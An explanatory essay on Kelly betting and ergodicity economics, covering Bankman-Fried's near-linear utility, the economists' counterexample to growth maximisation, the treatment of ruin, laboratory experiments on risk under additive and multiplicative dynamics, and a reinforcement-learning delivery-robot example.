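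The conclusion changes if there is a limit to what the player can usefully win. The LessWrong post describes a village where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite and each gold coin cures one of them, chosen at random. Someone with one gold coin can bet double or nothing, as often as they like, on a flip they win 51% of the time. If they stake everything each time, ten wins in a row would cure everyone, which gives each resident a 1 in 840 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the coin is spent at once. A commenter pointed out that betting one coin at a time would save the whole village with a probability of about 4%. When gains are capped and there is plenty of time, even a player who counts every life equally should make small bets. If only ten bets are allowed, staking everything each time is best again.

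Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, publicly defended betting as if his utility were nearly linear in the money he intended to give away. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) collects several of his statements. In a Twitter thread from December 2020, he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. He noted that the Kelly stake for someone with $100,000 is $10,000, but wrote that he would "probably do more like $50k" because his utility function was "closer to linear". Staking half of one's wealth each round would still give long-run growth of about 26% a round, against 81% for the Kelly stake, and growth turns negative only when the stake exceeds about 62% of wealth.

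Bankman-Fried's reason was that one donor's money is small compared with the trillions that others hold or spend. He suggested measuring the utility of wealth W by log(W + $1 trillion), which is almost a straight line when W is far below a trillion. This is a serious argument, and it works with Kelly's logarithm. For a single bet on the 60% coin, the ideal stake is 20% of W + $1 trillion, or more than $200 billion, so a donor with $10 billion should stake all of it.

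He made a similar case in an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He said that good has no diminishing returns ("more good is more good") and guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. He recalled that when he was deciding whether to start FTX, he gave it only a 20% chance of any success, but went ahead because success would be worth so much. 80,000 Hours later added a note to the transcript withdrawing its endorsement of him as a positive example.

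Sam Bankman-Fried took the argument much further in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a utilitarian like him should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then proposed a game, played repeatedly, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical on the assumption that the two Earths wouldn't interact. When Cowen suggested that repetition would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence." After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that any are left is 1 in 840.

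His argument about money doesn't carry over to this game. If a donor loses $10 billion, the other trillion can still do good, but if we lose the Earth, we don't have another. To accept Cowen's game, he needed the much stronger premise that each additional Earth is worth exactly as much as the first.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). Haghani and White think his attitude to risk may explain his story better than anything else, because someone who acted on it consistently would almost surely go bust before long. The LessWrong post puts the probability at 80% that the crash wouldn't have happened without this attitude, while a commenter blamed "criminally arrogant negligence" instead. FTX is a poor test of linear utility, since much of the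 money at risk belonged to customers who had never agreed to the bet. An honest gambler with the same preferences could have gone broke without taking customers' money.

### Staking less than the Kelly fraction

Many people who use Kelly's formula stake only part of the amount it gives, which is called *fractional Kelly* betting. Half of the Kelly stake on the 60% coin is 10%, which halves the swings but keeps about three quarters of the growth rate. It is also nearly the best stake for someone whose utility is −1/w, a more cautious function than the logarithm. In Ziemba's simulation, half-Kelly betting cut the share of players who lost more than half their money from 8.4% to 1%, and the unluckiest player ended with 145 instead of 18. But the median player ended with 8,043, less than half the median under full Kelly.

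For players who do want to maximise growth, the main reason to bet less is that they may have overestimated their advantage. Suppose a full-Kelly player believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The player stakes 20%, twice the correct amount, and the growth rate falls to slightly below zero. A half-Kelly player with the same mistaken belief stakes 10%, the correct amount, and gains 0.5% per toss. If the true figure is 51%, the full-Kelly player loses about 1.6% per toss and the half-Kelly player loses 0.3%.

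Uncertainty about the odds alone doesn't justify a smaller stake. The growth rate is linear in the probability of heads, so if a coin is equally likely to have a 55% or a 65% chance of heads, its average growth at any given stake is the same as for a 60% coin, and a stake of 20% is still best. Problems arise when players treat a noisy estimate as the true probability. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) models this situation with a perceived probability equal to the true one plus a random error.

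In the model, fractional Kelly does better than full Kelly on the 60% coin when the player's errors about the odds are large enough. Suppose a player perceives the chance of heads as 50% half the time and 70% the other half. With full Kelly, the player stakes either nothing or 40% and loses about 0.1% per toss on average. With half Kelly, the player stakes either nothing or 20% and gains 1%. If the errors are only five percentage points, full Kelly is slightly better, at 1.5% against 1.4%. In practice, gamblers also tend to overestimate their odds, because they pick the bets that look best, and a bet often looks best when they have overestimated its odds.

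Fractional Kelly requires a stake that can be divided. The Kelly stake in Cowen's game would be 2% of the Earth, but the game doesn't allow partial bets. Some writers say the development of advanced AI also puts everything at risk. In a bet like that, a gambler who doubts the odds can bet less only by finding a way to expose less. AI developers attempt this, among other things, when they release a system in stages.

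## The economists' counterexample to maximising growth

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020), a reply to Peters in *Nature Physics*, argues that maximising growth can lead to a disastrous choice. In its example, someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies their wealth each round by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10^−200,000, which leaves them with practically nothing.

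Both processes are multiplicative, so a growth-maximiser compares the expected logarithms of their growth factors. In base 10, these are

A: log₁₀ 0.001 = −3

B: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) = −19.0001

Process A has the higher growth rate, so the growth-maximiser chooses it and ends up with a thousandth of a cent. Someone who chooses B has $10 million after three rounds with probability 0.9999³ ≈ 0.9997. Doctor and colleagues assert that virtually everyone would prefer B, and it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing.

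Peters objects to expected wealth because a few lucky players can account for nearly all of it. The expected logarithm has the same defect here, except that the few are unlucky. The figure of −19 comes from a failure that only 3 in 10,000 owners experience.

Someone with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example counts against expected-utility theory with that function too. But the theory allows other utility functions. With Cramer's square root, one round of B multiplies expected utility by about 3.16 and one round of A multiplies it by 0.03, so someone with this utility function would choose B. A growth-maximiser can't switch functions, because multiplicative dynamics require the logarithm.

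### Three rounds and the long run

The obvious defence is that three rounds are too few. Growth optimality is a criterion for the long run, and Peters and Adamou accept that the owner of the slower-growing process might be ahead at any finite time, because the randomness disappears only in the infinite limit.

In the long run, A is better. For the first 50,000 rounds, the owner of B is ahead only if B has never failed, and that becomes steadily less likely.

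| Rounds | Chance that B's owner is richer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 6,932 | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

At one round a year, B's owner would remain more likely to be the richer of the two for nearly 7,000 years. A's owner would have less than a cent long before then, so whichever owner was richer would still have practically nothing.

Waiting longer doesn't justify the criterion in general, because Doctor and colleagues can adjust the example to any starting wealth and any finite number of rounds. Suppose B fails with a probability of one in a billion and a failure multiplies wealth by 10^−5,000,000,000. A still has the higher growth rate (−3 against about −4), but B's owner is now more likely to be the richer one for almost 700 million rounds. Any two processes with different growth rates have a horizon long enough to justify the criterion,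 but no single horizon is long enough for every pair.

A growth-maximiser might respond by choosing whichever process is more likely to be ahead when the game actually ends. That gives the sensible answer here, but it doesn't work as a general rule because its rankings can go in circles. Consider three independent lotteries:

- X pays $3 for certain.
- Y pays $2 with probability 60% and $6 otherwise.
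- Z pays $1 with probability 45% and $5 otherwise.

Lottery X beats lottery Y 60% of the time, Y beats lottery Z 67% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time, so someone following the rule would reject every lottery in favour of another. Paul Samuelson proved that the rule has this fault. Ranking lotteries by growth rate avoids the problem because each lottery has a single growth rate, but only in the infinite limit.

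In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) works out what preferences someone must have to maximise growth. He admits that "life is pre-asymptotic", and suggests that if two processes have the same growth rate, a person could prefer the one that converges to it sooner. This would break ties, but A and B have different growth rates, so it wouldn't change the choice between them.

One-off decisions are harder still, because Peters and Adamou treat the move from a single gamble to a process as choosing how the gamble repeats, and a decision that will never recur has no repetition to choose. Matthew Ford, a critic of ergodicity economics, argues in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* that the distinction between single and repeated gambles also depends partly on how they are described. Two tosses of the 50/40 coin are the same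 as one bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. If only final wealth matters, as Peters assumes, then anyone who applies different theories to the two tosses and the single bet has to explain what makes the two cases different.

Expected-utility theory has a related problem over long horizons. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2025) study a person who fixes a strategy in advance and cares only about wealth at a distant date. They show that for utility functions such as the square root or −1/w, expected utility comes to depend on a single frequency of good and bad rounds as the horizon grows. Unless utility is logarithmic, that frequency will almost certainly not occur. The best strategy is then the Kelly strategy for a world where that frequency does occur.

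The 60% coin illustrates their result. The square-root player stakes 38.5%, which is the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads 69.2% of the time. The 60% coin produces a share of heads that high about once in 2,000 runs of 300 tosses, and less than once in 10²⁴ runs of 3,000. A player with utility −1/w stakes about 10%, the Kelly stake for a 55% coin, and so prepares for worse luck than they will probably have. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should choose this way. But their result does give growth-maximisers an advantage over most expected-utility maximisers, because they plan for the long run that will almost surely happen.

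### When failure means zero

Defenders of the growth criterion could also object that the counterexample uses impossible sums of money. If a failure in the first round left B's owner with one cent, the expected logarithm for that round would be +0.9993, and the growth-maximiser would choose B. It would choose A only if a failure divided wealth by more than about 10^40,000. The objection is fair for dollars, but it doesn't apply to real ruin, which leaves people with nothing.

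A chance q of losing everything adds q ln 0, which is minus infinity, to an option's growth rate. Maximising growth therefore means rejecting a near-certain millionfold gain if it carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. It also means ranking that option below process A, whose owner loses 99.9% of their wealth every round but never reaches zero.

It follows that all options with some chance of total ruin tie, so even certain ruin ranks the same as a one-in-a-million chance of it. This matters because almost nothing people do has exactly zero chance of ending in disaster. If a company considers releasing an AI model now, releasing it later or not releasing it, and each option carries some chance of the company's ruin, all three tie.

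One way to break the ties is to compare the probabilities of ruin first and look at growth only when they are equal. That would rank a one in a million chance of ruin above a one in ten chance, as it should. But the smallest reduction in the chance of ruin would still outweigh any benefit, so a company would have to give up all its profits to lower the chance from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,001.

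Ford applies a similar argument to extinction. If ruin is a wholly special case, he argues, then the possibility of a catastrophic asteroid strike means either that everyone should work only on preventing one, or that nobody has a way to make decisions. He also doubts that ruin is easy to define. A gambler who has an advantage at a casino, but only the cash in their pocket, must stop playing when it runs out. Running out of cash is an absorbing state for the evening, but Ford finds it implausible that this gambler needs a different theory from someone who can buy more chips with a credit card.

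### Continuity and a finite cost of ruin

The infinite penalty violates an axiom of expected-utility theory called *continuity*, or the Archimedean axiom. Suppose someone prefers outcome x to y, and y to z, and must choose between having y for certain and a gamble that gives x with probability p and z otherwise. Continuity requires that they prefer the gamble for some p less than one, and prefer y for some p greater than zero.

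Let x be $10 million, y be a thousandth of a cent and z be total ruin. By the growth criterion, y is better than the gamble for every p below one, so the first requirement fails. Most people's behaviour fits continuity much better. They will drive across town to save a few dollars, although driving slightly increases their chance of dying that day.

Lawson's conditions for maximising growth include an Archimedean axiom, which he describes as a limit on how good or bad a process can be. His version mixes amounts of wealth, as a portfolio does, while the usual version mixes probabilities. This matters for ruin because an investor who puts 0.01% of their money into a firm that goes bankrupt loses only that 0.01%, while someone who takes a 0.01% chance of losing everything may lose everything. Lawson also requires the square of transformed wealth to have a finite average, which rules out a logarithmic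 transformation when wealth can be zero. His theory therefore leaves gambles that risk total ruin unranked, rather than ranking them at minus infinity.

Assigning ruin a finite cost restores continuity. If success brings a gain in utility of G compared with doing nothing and ruin a loss of K, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − q)G is greater than qK, or

q < G/(G + K)

If ruin is 99 times as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable chance of ruin is 1%. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the limit is 0.01%. The limit approaches zero as K grows, but reaches it only if K is infinite. With a finite K, options with different chances of ruin no longer tie, and a large enough benefit can justify a small enough risk.

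The difficulty is choosing K. One method is to keep the logarithm but set a floor on wealth. If someone with $10,000 counts losing everything as equivalent to having one cent left, ruin is a loss of six factors of ten, and they should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of it for a tenfold gain. If they set the floor at a billionth of a cent, ruin is a loss of 15 factors of ten and the limit falls to one in sixteen. The right floor depends on how bad they think ruin is, not on how wealth grows, and ergodicity economics is meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

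The forum post proposes an infinite penalty for a different reason. It argues that human extinction would destroy all future happiness, and that future happiness shouldn't count for less than present happiness. Another commenter replied that the sum is finite if there is a constant hazard of extinction anyway. If people live equally well every year and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the expected future is worth about 1,000 years of life at that level. For the total to be infinite, happiness would have to grow at least as fast as the chance of survival shrinks. The commenter thought this unrealistic in the long run, since even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would grow only with the cube of time. Charles Jones treats extinction as a finite loss in his economic model of AI.

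People can also give ruin extra weight without making it infinitely bad. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which a person ranks outcomes from worst to best and can give the extreme ones more weight than their probabilities warrant. They might treat a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin as if it were one in 1,000. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, Quiggin sees a link with Peters's concern about time, because someone who keeps taking small risks of extreme losses will very probably suffer one eventually.

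### Whether expected utility assumes ergodicity

Doctor and colleagues object more broadly that Peters attributes to economists an assumption about ergodicity that, in their view, only his own theory needs. Someone can use expected-utility theory for a decision they will make once, alone, and nobody has to receive the expected utility. If a coin toss gives a utility of either 0 or 10, its expected utility is 5, although neither outcome is worth 5. Peters wrote that he does not get to enjoy the average experience of his "multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues answer that people imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they plan for an uncertain future, and that doing so doesn't require parallel universes.

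The economists are right about the theory, whose standard axioms don't mention time. Peters responded in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and he and Adamou set out a longer defence in September 2026. Peters and Adamou now write that expected-utility maximisers "don't maximise utility" and are certain to lose it over time unless their utility function matches the dynamics.

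This last claim is too strong. The player with utility −1/w stakes about 10% on the 60% coin, and their wealth grows by about 1.5% per toss in the long run. Their utility therefore rises, even though their utility function isn't the logarithm. Their wealth almost surely grows more slowly than a Kelly player's, but whether this is a mistake depends on whether they wanted the fastest growth, which was already the point in dispute between Kelly's followers and Paul Samuelson.

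Some arguments on the economists' side also go too far. A commenter on the forum post argues that ergodicity economics can't compare a bet with fixed stakes to one with proportional stakes, because it measures the first in dollars and the second as a growth rate. The examples are a coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1, and a bet with a 99% chance of multiplying wealth by 100 and a 1% chance of losing a ten-thousandth of a percent. But Peters and Adamou's definition depends only on which player will be richer after a long enough time. The first player gains 50 cents a toss on average and the second multiplies their wealth by about 95 per bet, so the second will almost surely be richer.

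### An old idea with a new justification

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that maximising growth is always incompatible with expected-utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology. Peters agrees that the mathematics is old, so the dispute is about the justification.

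Eleven researchers, including Peters and Adamou, responded in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). They took Ford and Kay to be arguing that the theory applies only when no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make its results trivial. They replied that uncertainty is large where the theory applies, and that its predictions differ from those of expected-utility theory in experiments. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay answered that the reply misread their paper and that their criticism still holds.

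How much uncertainty remains depends on what one measures. After 300 tosses of the 60% coin, about a third of Kelly players who started with $25 have either less than $340 or more than $330,000. The growth rate per toss is much more predictable, varying by only about one percentage point either side of 2%. With more tosses, the spread in wealth keeps widening while the spread in growth rates narrows. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right that a growth-maximiser's wealth is highly uncertain. But the growth-maximising criterion doesn't account for that uncertainty, whereas in expected-utility theory a utility function determines how much of it to accept.

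Doctor and colleagues also argue that final wealth is the wrong thing to maximise. People spend money throughout their lives, want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income, and need more when raising children. Some outcomes aren't quantities, so they have no growth rate.

### What growth-maximisers should do with their savings

The economist Alexis Akira Toda made the harshest attack. Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, argues that the programme has produced few testable predictions, and begins with one that it does make. An investor divides their money between shares, with expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset with return r. To maximise growth, they should put a fraction

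θ = (μ − r)/σ²

of their wealth in shares. Under expected-utility theory, with the utility functions economists use most, the fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk and equals one for logarithmic utility.

If shares are expected to return five percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 16%, a growth-maximiser should hold 195% of their wealth in shares, which means borrowing almost as much as they own. An investor with γ = 4 should hold 49%. Growth-maximisers who agree about the market should all choose the same fraction, but real investors differ widely, and few borrow on this scale to buy shares. This is evidence against growth maximisation as a description of how people invest, but it also undermines Toda's title, because a theory that conflicts with evidence is falsifiable.

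Toda also compares the programme with Wikipedia's list of signs of pseudoscience, and notes that only three of Peters's 22 published papers appeared in journals even remotely related to economics. The choice of journals affects who reviewed the papers, but does not show whether they are correct.

Toda's better argument concerns a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement. In each period they earn an income, decide how much to spend, and divide the rest between shares and the safe asset. Any competent doctoral student in economics could solve this problem given the utility function, the incomes and the returns. Toda asks what ergodicity economists would advise. Taken literally, maximising the growth of wealth means spending nothing until the end, since money spent early can't grow.

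Peters and Adamou's general mapping doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only when the dynamics of wealth stay the same over time, and a person's income changes when they retire.

Their answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is stronger, because they predict that people's apparent taste for risk will change with the wealth dynamics, whereas standard expected-utility models treat it as a stable trait. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* by exposing people to different dynamics, as an earlier experiment in Copenhagen had. Doctor and colleagues don't think a failure of expected-utility theory in such an experiment would overturn economics, since economists have known for decades that people often violate it, and many already use alternatives such as prospect theory.

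## Laboratory tests in Copenhagen and Brussels

Three experiments, two in Copenhagen and one in Brussels, have tested whether people become more cautious when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up. The Copenhagen researchers measured caution with a *risk-aversion parameter*, η (the Greek letter eta). They assumed that people choose the gamble with the highest expected value of

f(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or ln x if η = 1

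where x is the player's wealth in the game. With η = 0, only the average outcome matters. With η = 1, f is the logarithm. Higher values mean more caution, and negative values describe people who like risk. Suppose a coin toss will leave a player with either 500 or 2,000 points. Someone with η = 0 values this as much as 1,250 points for certain, someone with η = 1 as much as 1,000, and someone with η = 2 as much as 800.

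Ergodicity economics predicts that everyone has η = 0 under additive dynamics and η = 1 under multiplicative dynamics. If each person instead has one fixed utility function, η can differ between people, but each person should have the same η under both dynamics.

### Eighteen people in a brain scanner

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people on two days, excluding one other person who fell asleep and another who never learned the task. Each day, participants received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and lay in a brain scanner while abstract images changed their balance. They saw nine images a day, each at least 37 times. On the additive day, each image always added or subtracted the same amount, up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image always multiplied the balance by the same factor, from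 roughly a half to roughly two. Nobody told the participants that the two days followed different rules.

They then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two of the images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied them to the participant's balance and paid out what was left, within limits of 0 and 2,000 kroner.

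The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Participants' η rose by an average of 1.001, almost exactly the predicted 1. Every participant's estimates were closer to the growth-maximising prediction than to a fixed η.

In 25 of the choices each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. Participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. A growth-maximiser should rarely have chosen it on the additive day. The shift between days was in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence that people ignored risk on the additive day comes from the model fitted to all the choices, not from the ones that best separate the two theories.

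### Objections to the first experiment

In 2020, Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of the study for analysing each choice as if it were the only one and the participant received its outcome immediately. But participants could spend only their final payout, so a proper test of expected utility would apply the utility function to that payout.

Doctor and colleagues also thought multiplicative outcomes were harder to judge. People tend to avoid gambles whose odds they can't work out, so participants might have been more cautious on the multiplicative day even if their utility functions hadn't changed.

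Their other objection was that the researchers kept wealth within bounds, so the dynamics weren't fully additive or multiplicative. During the learning phase, the researchers discarded any sequence of images that would take a balance below 0 or above 5,000 kroner. Collins, in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 unrestricted sequences for each day. On the additive day, 90% fell below zero at some point, while on the multiplicative day 92% rose above 5,000. Participants therefore learned from additive sequences without the worst losses and multiplicative sequences without the biggest gains. Meder and colleagues reply that the limits didn't affect the gambles people later chose between, and that they made the two days more alike. Collins suspects that learning from the restricted sequences still influenced people's choices.

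The limits on pay could matter even more. On the additive day, the floor and the ceiling are equally far from the initial 1,000 kroner, so they cut off large losses and large gains about equally. On the multiplicative day, a balance can't fall below zero, so only the ceiling has any effect. A player who knew about the limits and wanted the highest expected payout would be cautious on the multiplicative day but not on the additive one. If the researchers cut larger winnings to 2,000 kroner, a rough calculation gives this player an η near 1 on the multiplicative day and near 0 on the additive day, just like a growth-maximiser. But the instructions that Meder and colleagues quote don't mention a ceiling, so this explanation works only if participants knew or guessed there was one.

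### Brussels students and a clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, replaced the images with numbers. They analysed 80 online choices from each of 81 economics students, half under additive dynamics and half under multiplicative. Apart from ten easy questions that checked students' attention, every choice was between two bets with the same expected value but different risk.

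For example, one bet might multiply wealth by 0.7 or 1.3, and the other by 0.9 or 1.1. Both leave wealth unchanged on average, but a loss and a gain together leave the player with 91% of their wealth under the first bet and 99% under the second. The safer bet always gives faster long-run growth under multiplicative dynamics, but under additive dynamics wealth grows equally fast with either bet, so a growth-maximiser would be indifferent.

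Some of the students, chosen at random, saw a clock counting up beside each choice. The researchers set no deadline but hoped the clock would make students answer more intuitively. The median completion time was 579 seconds with the clock and 694 seconds without it. Under additive dynamics, both groups chose the safer bet about equally often. Under multiplicative dynamics, students with the clock chose the safer bet more often than those without it (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues concluded that intuitive decisions tend to favour long-run growth.

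This is weak support for ergodicity economics. The researchers thought risk was too hard to compare between the two settings, so they compared students with and without a clock within each setting. They didn't test whether people become more cautious when outcomes multiply. They found an effect of the clock in only one setting, but they would need a separate test to show that the effect differs between settings. The safer bet also appeals to anyone who dislikes risk, whether or not they care about growth. And only the six students with the most money at the end won prizes, which can make risky bets more attractive.

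### The 2026 experiment

Skjold and colleagues reused the Copenhagen design with more participants and let them see how their wealth changed. Ole Peters is one of the authors, so it helps that the team published its design and planned analysis as *Are risk preferences optimal?* in 2023, before collecting the data. The team planned to test at least 50 people and stop once the data were ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. It recruited 68 people and excluded ten, eight of them because they hadn't learned the images well enough.

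Each participant did an additive session and a multiplicative session, in random order. Each session began with a learning task, which participants started with 1,000 points, shown on the screen. When they pressed a key, a wheel spun and one of nine images appeared and changed their points. In the additive session, for instance, one image always added 309.5 points and another always took away 49. In the multiplicative session, one image always multiplied the total by 1.184 and another by 0.649. Participants watched 135 of these changes per session, about 15 for each image. After every 45, they took a short test in which they picked the better of two images, and their points went back to 1,000.

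Participants then made 160 decisions per session, each between two gambles. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images. They had 2.2 seconds to choose, then saw the coin land and their points change. The researchers left out pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so every choice was between a wider and a narrower range of outcomes.

In the multiplicative session, a participant might choose between a gamble with factors of 0.427 and 2.164 and one with factors of 0.841 and 1.446. Someone with η = 0 would take the first because its average is higher, 1.30 against 1.14. But one loss and one win multiply wealth by 0.92 under the first gamble and by 1.22 under the second, so someone with η = 1 would take the second. In the additive session, a participant with 1,000 points might choose between a gamble that loses 407 or wins 440.5 and one that loses 144.5 or wins 108.5. A growth-maximiser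 would take the first, which gains 17 points on average while the second loses 18. Someone with logarithmic utility, judging this choice alone, would prefer the second.

| | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodicity economics predicts | 0 | 1 |
| A fixed utility function predicts | Any value | The same value |
| Meder and colleagues found | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues found | 0.10 | 1.06 |

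All 58 participants had a higher η in the multiplicative session. Those who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44). Skjold and colleagues conclude that dynamics and personality both matter, but dynamics mattered far more in this experiment.

The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average because individual choices are noisy, so 58 out of 58 is weaker evidence than 58 separate measurements would be. But the group estimates also differ by more than chance can easily explain, with 95% ranges of −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive session and 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative session.

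### What the new design fixed

The new design resolves the objection about the learning phase because the researchers chose the images at random and did not restrict wealth. They still kept wealth within a range during the decision task so that the choices would remain informative.

It partly answers the objection about intermediate amounts. Every choice now changed the participants' points, not just ten chosen at random, and they could see the change. But they still received money only at the end, and the analysis scores each choice separately by its effect on current points.

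The researchers also checked whether multiplicative images were harder to learn, and found no systematic difference in test performance between the two sessions. But someone can pass these tests by learning the order of the images from worst to best, without knowing how large their effects are. Choosing well between a wide and a narrow gamble depends on the size of those effects, so participants may still have found the multiplicative gambles harder to judge.

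Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, calls the finding "a strong result" but sees a problem with how participants were paid. Each person's payout depended on their share of the points earned by a group of ten, which capped winnings and made extra points worth less to someone who already had a large share. As in the first experiment, this can make caution profitable when wealth multiplies.

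Letting participants see their wealth also strengthens an objection by Adam Goldstein, which Collins discusses. Goldstein argues that people with a fixed utility function would also appear less cautious under additive dynamics if they planned several rounds ahead. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 would refuse a single chance to win $50 or lose $40, but might take it as the first of several bets in the hope of getting above $200, where they would accept even a single bet. Under multiplicative dynamics, logarithmic utility favours the same choice at every level of wealth, so planning ahead makes no difference. Collins doubted that this could explain the first experiment, because participants couldn't see their balance, but in the 2026 experiment they could. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in both halves of the decision task, which counts slightly against Goldstein's explanation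 because planning ahead should matter less as the end approaches.

Collins also points out that participants had money outside the laboratory. The average payout for performance was about $75, a tiny part of most people's wealth. Someone maximizing the growth rate of their total wealth should have been almost indifferent to risk in both sessions. An η near 1 suggests that participants treated the game as a separate pot of money. That behavior needs a psychological explanation, which ergodicity economics was supposed to make unnecessary.

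### How people choose and how they should choose

Even if people do maximise growth whenever gains compound, it doesn't follow that they should. Skjold and colleagues call this behaviour optimal because it makes wealth grow fastest over time, but Paul Samuelson argued that a person may reasonably want something else. What most people do is also a poor guide to what is wise. Many of Haghani and Dewey's players bet on tails despite knowing that the coin favoured heads. Likewise, violations of expected-utility theory show that the theory describes people badly, not that its advice is wrong.

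One possible reply is that evolution would have given people good instincts about growth. Collins tests this with a simulation of two types of animal. The cautious type always has one offspring, while the gambling type has an equal chance of averaging 1.5 or 0.6. If every animal's luck is independent, the gamblers' population grows by about 5% a generation and comes to far outnumber the cautious type. But if all the descendants of one animal share the same luck in each generation, nearly every family of gamblers shrinks, and eventually all the gamblers die out. Natural selection can therefore favour either caution or gambling, depending on whether risks are independent or shared.

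None of the experiments exposed anyone to ruin. The Copenhagen participants could end up earning nothing from their gambles, but they couldn't lose their own money, and they received a fee for taking part. The students in Brussels played with imaginary money. Skjold and colleagues give the lack of real losses, the short timeframe and the controls on wealth as reasons people might not behave exactly as the theory predicts.

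Every factor in the multiplicative sessions was greater than zero, so no gamble could wipe out a player's wealth. Points could fall below zero in the 2026 additive session, but Skjold and colleagues excluded any choice that might have led to this, because their formula doesn't work for negative wealth. The excluded choices were the ones that most resembled a risk of ruin. They suggest that the slight caution they found in the additive session (an η of 0.10 instead of 0) may reflect life outside the laboratory, where people who run out of money face interest payments or default.

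## A delivery robot that can be destroyed

The laboratory experiments left out ruin, but robot builders have to plan for it. Many robots and software agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual objective is to maximise expected total reward. Baumann and colleagues use the example of a delivery robot to argue that this objective can mislead.

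The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% risk per trip that somebody will destroy the robot. The safe route goes around the crowd and takes 20 steps. A direct trip earns 90 points with probability 99%, or about 89 on average, while a safe trip always earns 80. A robot that maximizes its average score per trip would therefore always go through the crowd. Baumann and colleagues object that somebody will almost surely destroy such a robot eventually, after which it earns nothing, whereas a robot on the safe route can keep earning indefinitely.

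### Counting the whole working life

The objection is correct about the average for a single trip. But the expected total over many trips already includes the loss of future deliveries, as it did for the company planning a thousand releases. The robot earns its 90 points on trip k only if it survives the first k trips, which has probability 0.99^k. Over n direct trips, the expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n)

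This never exceeds 8,910 points, because the robot completes 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it. The safe route earns 80n, which grows without limit.

| Direct trips | Expected total, direct | Safe total, same number of trips | Safe total, same time | Chance the direct robot survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 400 | 90% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 920 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 37% |
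| 190 | 7,590 | 15,200 | 7,600 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.004% |

If both routes get the same number of trips, the safe one pulls ahead at the 23rd. That comparison favors the safe route, because each of its trips takes twice as long. If both robots work for the same length of time, the safe one doesn't catch up until its 95th trip, which takes as long as 190 trips on the risky route.

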